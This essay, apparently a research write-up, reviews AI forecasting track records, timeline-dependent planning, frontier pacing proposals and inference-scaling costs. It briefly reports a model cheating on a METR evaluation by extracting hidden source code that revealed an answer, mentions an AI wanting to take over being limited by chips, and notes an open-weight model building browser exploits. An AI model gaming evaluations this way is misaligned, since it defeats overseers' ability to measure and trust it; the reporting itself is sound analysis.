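When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The expert figure implies a doubling every seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run trend. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview.

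The panel's longer-range forecast now looks too slow as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. AI would reach that horizon in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every seven months from the May measurement.

The measurements themselves are uncertain, though. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's human task times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The true May figure could then be anywhere from 1 hour 21 minutes to 7 hours 8 minutes, so we can't tell whether AI had reached the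 experts' 3.4 hours.

Newer models are even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that revealed an answer. METR also warns that its older task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it added longer tasks and found that the best models could do about a week's work. That suggests the LEAP forecasts were far too low, although completing some week-long tasks is a weaker result than reaching an 80% horizon of a week.

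Even a good forecaster's predictions can quickly become outdated. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours by December, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence.

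### Famous mathematics problems

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Bauschard recounts that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

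LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This has happened, so the forecast was right in the sense that it put the chance above 50%. But if the chance was the same every year, the forecast implies only about 8% by the end of 2026, and the researchers' forecast implies about 5%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

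Some people did predict this kind of progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with doing so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Revenue, risk and everyday use

Respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI but still badly underestimated its revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would triple at most, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

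Revenue forecasts were too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 was too low, since the leading company in its scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score (the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, where lower is better) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about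 anyone's skill, but these forecasts were not as accurate as the benchmark forecasts.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have had mixed accuracy. People expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. The 2025 respondents thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

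An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy looked at a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters there also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated growth in computation and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So the recent underestimates of revenue may not be typical of economic forecasts.

### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete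 by 2021.

Only one in five predictions succeeded, but the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also grades each prediction as simply a hit or a miss, so a short delay counts the same as a long one. Hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's deadline, while Todd's rule for company leaders allows for a delay of at most a year.

The State of AI Report has a longer record and makes its predictions a year ahead. By its own count, 33 of its 69 graded predictions since 2018 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't. The predictions from 2025 did worse than usual, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. The wrong ones included predictions that a major retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that a game generated by AI in real time would be the year's most-watched title on Twitch.

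The State of AI Report has also made the opposite mistake. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion. Its *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that the robots' commercial prospects may still be poor, but investors put money in without waiting to find out.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 it predicted that a new kind of image model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this prediction as correct, citing a model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored slightly lower.

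### A group that was wrong in both directions

The AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. It concluded that progress ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, based on an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. For time horizons, the result depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model at AI 2027's pace, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

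The group's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. That speed-up would be five months ahead of AI 2027. But METR's range for the overall speed-up at Anthropic went as low as 1.3-fold. If AI accounted for 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and the August model might not have been far off. This failure is less certain than a wrong benchmark forecast because nobody can observe the speed-up from AI directly.

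### When can a forecast be scored?

Any review that scores forecasts before their deadlines will overstate how often forecasts were too slow. If someone forecasts a benchmark score for December 2026, AI can beat it in July, but nobody can say the forecast was too high until December is over. When Todd published his review in October, he could already count the superforecasters' $90 billion as too low, but he could not yet score his own forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies, which he suspects is too high.

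The track record of AGI forecasts is biased in the opposite direction. Until AGI exists, we can only score forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those, such as Hans Moravec's forecast of 2010, were too early. A list of them would suggest that people expect AGI too soon, even if most people's dates were decades too late.

Judgments about a forecast's accuracy can also change within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Six months later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

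### How many independent tests are there?

Todd's errors on mathematics, programming and time horizons look like several pieces of evidence, but they probably share one cause, which is that the faster trend since 2024 continued. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in its review tend to rise together. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they reveal as much about a forecaster's average bias as

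n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions are worth about two.

Adding forecasters doesn't help much when they use the same information. Everyone in the 2025 survey saw the same outdated revenue figure, and most of LEAP's panel probably looked at the same METR graph.

Other periods would be better tests, and they don't all show the same bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts after ChatGPT came out and judged them "just right" overall. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters greatly underestimated spending on training. Forecasters have underestimated AI for the past two years, but that doesn't mean they always will.

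### From benchmarks to the date of transformative AI

Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results therefore give little reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's.

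Some forecasters who expect transformative AI to arrive late, such as Ege Erdil, doubt that benchmarks measure how well AI can do real work, so an AI could score 100% on FrontierMath without changing their minds. Revenue is harder for them to dismiss because customers pay for AI they find useful, though those customers may be using it for tasks that are a small part of any job.

METR's November tests included work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The recent forecast errors come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so forecasts about harder-to-grade work may not err in the same way.

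Skill may not carry over from short forecasts to long ones either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, since predicting next year's scores correctly is weak evidence that someone is right about 2045.

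Still, forecasters whose dates rest on slow benchmark progress ought to move them. Suppose someone expects to wait W years, a share s of that wait is for the kind of progress benchmarks measure, and this progress turns out to be k times as fast as they assumed. The new wait is

W × (1 − s + s/k)

LEAP's experts gave a conditional median of 2050 for AGI, so W is 24 years. Their forecast for 2026 implied that time horizons would double every seven months. If time horizons actually double every four months, k is 1.75.

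| Share of the wait that depends on benchmark progress (made up) | New wait | New date |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13.7 years | about 2040 |
| Half | 18.9 years | 2045 |
| A tenth | 23 years | 2049 |

The same forecasting error could therefore bring the date forward by ten years or by one. Faster progress on benchmarks might also speed up the rest, and then even the date in the bottom row would be too late.

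## How should plans depend on when transformative AI is expected?

The expected date matters most for projects that take years to produce results and for policies that are hard to undo. Nobody knows the date, so most planners should prepare for an early arrival while keeping some slower projects going. They should divide their effort according to how likely each date is.

### Planning for a range of dates

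In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and plan for the whole range. Well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone who settles on a span of a few years must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many forecasters are also unsure themselves. Early in 2026, even Kokotajlo gave TED-AI only a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, with 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later still. By these numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

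Ord warns policymakers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt. Waiting for more certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until AI is about to transform the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

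The dates people argue about have also moved closer. Toner (2025) wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that "long" timelines had become "crazy short". Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, so the old argument for starting at once applies to their timelines too.

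### Should plans favour an early date?

Each person's preparation probably does more good if transformative AI arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to prepare. Only people working now can reduce the dangers of AI that arrives in 2028, while researchers in 2040 can still work on AI that arrives in 2045. People working now also have a better idea of what to prepare for if AI arrives early, since the companies and technology of 2028 will probably resemble today's. An early arrival may also be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce.

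Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gave reasons to leave much of the direct research until later. Distant threats are hard to foresee, so someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have built another kind, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too soon could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. But an hour spent recruiting people or correcting a field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits would accumulate.

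He made an exception for research that has to happen in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers they have. If making AI safe takes a long chain of discoveries, some of the research has to start well in advance.

Ord therefore recommended building up people, money and influence for about a decade and then moving towards direct research. At the time, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That decade ended in 2024, and his median date for transformative AI is now 12 years away, so his reasoning supports doing much more direct work.

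Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on the choice. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so he assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth less the more work other people will do. The value of an hour on the "soon" problem, relative to an hour on the "later" one, is

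(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives in that period, n is how well people can aim their work today, and r is the total work they will have done by the time they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

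Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Early work on the later problem then has longer to grow, which cancels out the advantage of working on the more urgent one. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The value of work on the more urgent problem relative to the later one is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

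He designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were also very rough. Only five people estimated the ratio of total work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30.

His "soon" period ends in 2035. Suppose arrival by then is now about as likely as arrival in the following 50 years, which is not far from what Ord's forecast implies. If the other estimates still held, work for an early arrival would be 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times in the second. Those estimates may no longer hold, because early scenarios get far more attention than in 2015. Ord thinks that people who work on the dangers of AI already prepare heavily for an early date, perhaps too heavily, while governments and most academics do too little.

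### Slow projects and a different world

If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president as today, and mostly the same companies would probably lead the field. By 2035, a financial crash might have ruined those companies. AI might have caused double-digit unemployment, which would change what voters want from regulation, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. The technology itself might also be different, since the language models that dominate AI today did not exist nine years ago.

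Ord concludes that people who take late dates seriously should put less effort into plans that depend on who runs today's companies and governments, and should be less willing to compromise their values to please those leaders. They should also stay open to policies that no legislature would pass in 2026, since years of high unemployment might make some of them popular.

A late date also leaves time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a government department. In 2009, Ord helped launch Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI might come too soon for it to matter. Both projects succeeded in a period when AGI turned out to be far enough away, so they are weak evidence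 about how often slow projects will succeed from now on.

Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. For someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues about TED-AI, the reduction is at least 35%. Ord guesses that a person whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, after allowing for the risk of being late and for how few people work on AI safety now.

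### A quick project or a slow one?

Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that project A is worth 1 if transformative AI is more than two years away and nothing otherwise. Project B is worth 5 if it is more than eight years away and nothing otherwise. A might be a briefing for legislators and B a new research institute. B has the higher expected value if

5 × P(more than 8 years) > P(more than 2 years)

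So B is the better choice when the chance that transformative AI is more than eight years away is over a fifth of the chance that it is more than two years away. The table compares the projects under a made-up short forecast, Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, and a broad forecast similar to Ord's. The second row assumes that Kokotajlo's probability for each presidential term is spread evenly across that term.

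| Forecast | More than 2 years | More than 8 years | Value of A | Value of B | Early weight at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.40 | A is already ahead |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 72% | 31% | 0.72 | 1.55 | 3.0 |
| Broad | 95% | 65% | 0.95 | 3.25 | 8.7 |

B is worth twice as much as A even on Kokotajlo's forecast, because he gave a substantial chance to dates well after his median. He has since moved his dates earlier, which helps A.

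These values count a success equally whenever AI arrives. If early preparation matters more, suppose a success counts *w* times as much when AI arrives between two and eight years from now. Only A helps in that period, so its value becomes

*w* × P(2 to 8 years) + P(more than 8 years)

B's value doesn't change. The last column of the table shows how large *w* must be for A to overtake it.

Cotton-Barratt's estimates imply a weight of 15 in the first model (1.5 × 10) and 3 in the second. His periods are much longer than those in the example, so these weights are only rough guides. A weight of 15 makes A better on all three forecasts, while a weight of 3 leaves B far ahead on the broad forecast and about level with A on Kokotajlo's. Two people with the same broad forecast could therefore choose different projects because only one of them expects their work to attract more people.

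A large funder can also support both projects. If the first million dollars does more good than the second in each, splitting the money may be better than giving it all to the project with the higher value in the table.

### How fast should funders spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can invest money or spend it on safety research and on influence over AI developers. It calculates how quickly the funder should spend to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

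| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They estimate that actual spending is no more than 3% a year, below every figure in the table. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to arrive soon, but for saving if it is likely to arrive late. In the late case, small amounts of preparation do little good, and the funder needs time to build up enough money to make a difference.

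Cook and Corlouer rarely found it worthwhile for a funder who expects AGI soon to save money in case it comes late. A funder who expects AGI late should sometimes spend quickly in case it comes early, especially if influence over developers will fade or become more expensive.

The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. A six-month alarm, with 10% of the money available to spend in response, improved the result by 36%. A one-year alarm with 20% available improved it by 56%. But funders would need to recognise the alarm and have a plan ready. Lifland and colleagues reacted to METR's assessment of Anthropic much as if it were a fire alarm, while many other forecasters still expect AGI decades from now.

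Cook and Corlouer's percentages are less reliable than the direction of their results. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" on each estimate and sometimes no more. He assumed unspent money would at first grow by 20% a year. Over half of the $32.3 billion he counted as available to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, the next month shows that money saved for a late date may be gone when the funder needs it.

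### Export controls as a bet on timing

American controls on chip exports to China show how the expected date can decide whether a policy is a good idea. The controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power now, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035, Ord points out, China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips and might even be ahead. He says the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

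Suppose the controls would keep China behind for the next eight years and leave it ahead after that. From the American government's point of view, they are worth having if

benefit × P(within 8 years) > later cost × P(more than 8 years)

In the two-project example, the controls would be worth having on the short forecast even if the later cost were 11 times the benefit. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the cost could be about twice the benefit, and on the broad forecast it would have to be less than about half the benefit. Someone who gives early arrivals more weight should accept a higher cost in each case.

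The later drawback is uncertain, because China might have built the industry anyway, in which case the controls would only have brought it forward. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists export controls among the policies that preserve options until AI's effects become clearer. That describes their effect over the next few years well. But if Ord's worry is right, they eventually remove an option, because lifting the controls wouldn't make China's new chip industry disappear.

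### Pacing AI development

In 2026 many AI company employees decided that transformative AI was close enough to justify preparing to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 28 July 2026) reported on their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) quotes a reader who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

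The letter's request makes sense for a wide range of arrival dates. If transformative AI comes early, governments will need those tools soon. If it comes late, they will have paid for some research and negotiation without holding AI back.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

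Their support had produced no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's essay, though the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Democrats take control of Congress in January and may try to pass some, but the White House may resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei warned in June that Congress can take several years to act. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a law that takes that long will come too late to affect how companies first use it.

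*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. VandeHei and Allen report that the legislation would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and might let the government block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too large to give up, and that companies can build it safely.

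David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the businesses that make small custom models can't. This objection is stronger if transformative AI is 20 years away, because small companies could then bear those costs for decades before the rules prevent any catastrophe. Its strength also depends on how Congress drafts the law. A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would not affect small custom models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

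In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving AI companies control over the pace and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that froze every company's position would help whichever was ahead. This is a reason for a government to set and enforce the rules, which Amodei also wants, but it has little bearing on how fast development should go.

### Is a short wait enough?

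Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. VandeHei and Allen add that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

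Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach a critical level. The table shows the longest delay that each wait could cause over six generations. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

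| Proposal | Wait for each model | Longest total delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current experiment | 14 days | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | about 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's suggestion | 9 months | 4.5 years |

The actual delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Even the maximum delay in Anthropic's experiment is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. Amodei calls the experiment a first small step, and its main use may be to test whether a company can follow such a rule.

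Lifland and colleagues argue that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, the best response is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe before using it to build its successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, so an American company that builds it first may not stay ahead for long.

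The case for an immediate pause depends heavily on expecting Superhuman AI Researchers in 2027. Someone who expects them in 2045 can share the fears about safety behind that case and still prefer to spend the next decade on research and negotiating an agreement. Someone who gives 2027 only a 20% chance has a harder choice, because an immediate pause would probably come too early but might prevent an irreversible mistake.

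### Rules that don't depend on a date

Some rules take effect when AI reaches a certain ability or speed, so legislators don't have to agree on a forecast. A 60-day waiting period partly works this way, because it slows development more when new models come faster. If a new generation arrives once a year, the wait takes up a sixth of the time between models. If AI research speeds up until new generations are ready every two months, the wait could halve the pace. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly may accept such a rule, since they expect it to have little effect.

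Some proposals use risk as the trigger. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards work before their AI crosses each new threshold of intelligence.

These rules require someone to measure AI's abilities or risks accurately, which may be hard when the strongest models are secret and companies have a reason to make them look weaker. Forethought's proposal also makes an exception if keeping the commitment would put a company behind a clearly less cautious rival. If two companies each consider the other less cautious, neither will slow down.

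Triggers also have to be in place before AI reaches them. A government that expects to need a rule in 2040 but could need it in 2028 has to start building the means to enforce it now, even if the rule goes unused for a decade.

### When a forecast changes the date

Forecasts can alter the policies and investments that determine when AI arrives. Suppose transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows down. Suppose too that publishing a forecast of probability *p* creates a *p*/2 chance of a slowdown that pushes it past 2030. The true chance is then

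0.6 × (1 − *p*/2)

If a forecaster publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 42%. The forecast that stays correct after publication is 46%, because putting 0.46 into the formula gives about 0.46.

Publishing a forecast can also start a race, in which companies and governments invest more to avoid losing. Suppose publishing a forecast of *p* instead adds *p*/5 to the chance. Publishing 60% then raises the true chance from 60% to 72%, and only a forecast of 75% would still be correct after it was published.

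Both effects are plausible. Amodei says the faster progress since the summer helped persuade him to slow down, but he admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it. Their model treats AGI's arrival date as fixed, which makes it less useful to a funder whose main aim is to delay AGI.

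The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate or steal. If so, American policy has more influence over when transformative AI arrives than the usual picture of a race suggests. If Chinese companies could make similar progress alone, the same slowdown would mostly change which country develops it first.

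Forecasters can make their dates easier to use by giving one that assumes no slowdown in development and, separately, the probability of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues give such a date, so if governments delay AI beyond 2027, the delay won't show whether their forecast was right.

### Acting too early or too late

A government that acts too late may have no laws in place and no time to pass them, and some harms from AI could be permanent. Acting too early usually wastes money and time, but society can recover from that more easily. This difference justifies taking precautions against an early arrival even when a later one is more likely.

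But acting too early can do serious harm. People may abandon useful careers or spend savings that would have done more good later. Slowing AI development delays cures as well as dangers. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Slowing AI development too early can also use up time that would be more valuable later. The AI Futures Project warns that fixing the share of computation companies may use for AI development would add time mostly while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research. If voters or governments will tolerate only two years of restrictions, starting them five years too soon could leave none for the period that matters most.

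The damage to credibility is harder to avoid. Cotton-Barratt notes that if a forecaster gives an early arrival a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, people will often conclude that the chance was practically zero. Ord expects something similar if 2027 passes without a transformation, because so many people took AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Those who warned about AI might then have less influence in 2035, when their warnings could be more accurate. They therefore have good reason to explain now that they are preparing for transformative AI in 2027 because it is possible, and that their plans also allow for it to arrive much later.

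## What changes if the first transformative AI is cheap or expensive to run?

If the first transformative AI costs far more to run than people cost to employ, most workers will have longer to prepare for it. But a high price would do much less to delay automated AI research, or dangerous uses that need only a few copies. Whoever has the most money and chips would also get access first. Two governments that expect transformative AI in the same year could therefore need quite different plans if they expect different running costs.

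Toby Ord illustrated the difference in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. If AI could do human-level work for 10 cents an hour, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to it. At $10,000 an hour, it might change very little at first.

### Why might the first systems be expensive?

Developers can make AI more capable by spending more on training, or by inference scaling, which means letting the finished model do more computation on each task. Ord compares training to an employee's education, and inference to the time the employee spends on a report. In late 2024, news reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing disappointing gains. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord asked what would change if developers relied on inference scaling instead. He revised his answers eight months later in a technical report, *Inference Scaling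 and AI Governance* (2025).

The original essay has a rule of thumb for comparing inference with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

To match ten times as much pre-training (one order of magnitude), a developer needs about 27 times as much inference (10^(1/0.7)). But a model with ten times the pre-training would usually be larger, and so would cost about three times as much to run. Relying on inference therefore makes each task eight or nine times as expensive as running the larger model, close to the factor of ten that Ord used in the interview.

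He supposed there that transformative AI might need 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. If all of that came from inference scaling, a system that would otherwise cost $1 an hour to run would cost $10,000 an hour.

The extreme case, in which the first transformative AI costs 10,000 times more to run than it otherwise would, now looks unlikely, because the recent fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss shows that pre-training still brings gains. But developers also still improve performance by using more computation on each task, as GPT-6 Astra's costs on Tencent's benchmark show, so the first transformative AI could easily cost more than paying people to do the same work.

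### Fewer copies and a slower effect on jobs

When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei has estimated that a company could run millions. If a fleet of chips could run ten million copies of a cheap model, it could run only 100,000 copies of a model that needs 100 times as much computation. Ord adds that the company could instead run all ten million copies, each 100 times more slowly. Either way, the copies together do 1% as much work per day.

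The number of copies would grow as companies installed more and better chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li of Epoch AI estimated that the amount of agent work the world's chips could support grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a company's fleet grew 4.6-fold a year, its 100,000 copies would become ten million in about three years, even if the model never became more efficient. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take almost five years.

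Because of the same growth, the number of copies also depends on when the AI arrives. An AI that takes 100 times as much computation to run, but arrives three years later, could start with as many copies as a cheaper one that arrives now.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar calculation for real chips, based on projected shipments of memory from 2025 through 2027. Running today's best models nonstop, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, they could match 8 billion. If a model needed 100 times as much computation as today's best, they could match only 1.4 million to 7 million, far fewer than the about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

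A high price would also interrupt the feedback loop in which an AI's owner sells its work at a profit and uses the money to buy more chips and run more copies. This loop can start immediately if the first human-level AI costs less than human workers, but if it costs more, few employers will want it until the price falls. Ord expects the price to fall in steps, perhaps from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000 and $1,000, with new buyers at each step.

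In the meantime, researchers could study the system and politicians could see what was coming. Ord suggests that even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the $6 million. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that a superhuman AI that wanted to take over would not have enough chips to run the copies it needed. But this protection might not last, because an AI that is good at research could find ways to make itself cheaper to run. OpenAI has already used GPT-5.6 Sol to help cut its running costs.

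### Stolen models, open models and training thresholds

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If most of the cost comes from running the model, someone who steals the weights still has to pay most of it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord concluded that stolen weights would then be less valuable. He thought open-weight models would be less useful and less dangerous.

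By October he had softened this to "somewhat" less, because some criminals care about only a few tasks. A group that wants help with a chemical or biological weapon could use an enormous amount of computation on a handful of questions. With enough inference, more of the existing models might answer them.

A recent test supports this correction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

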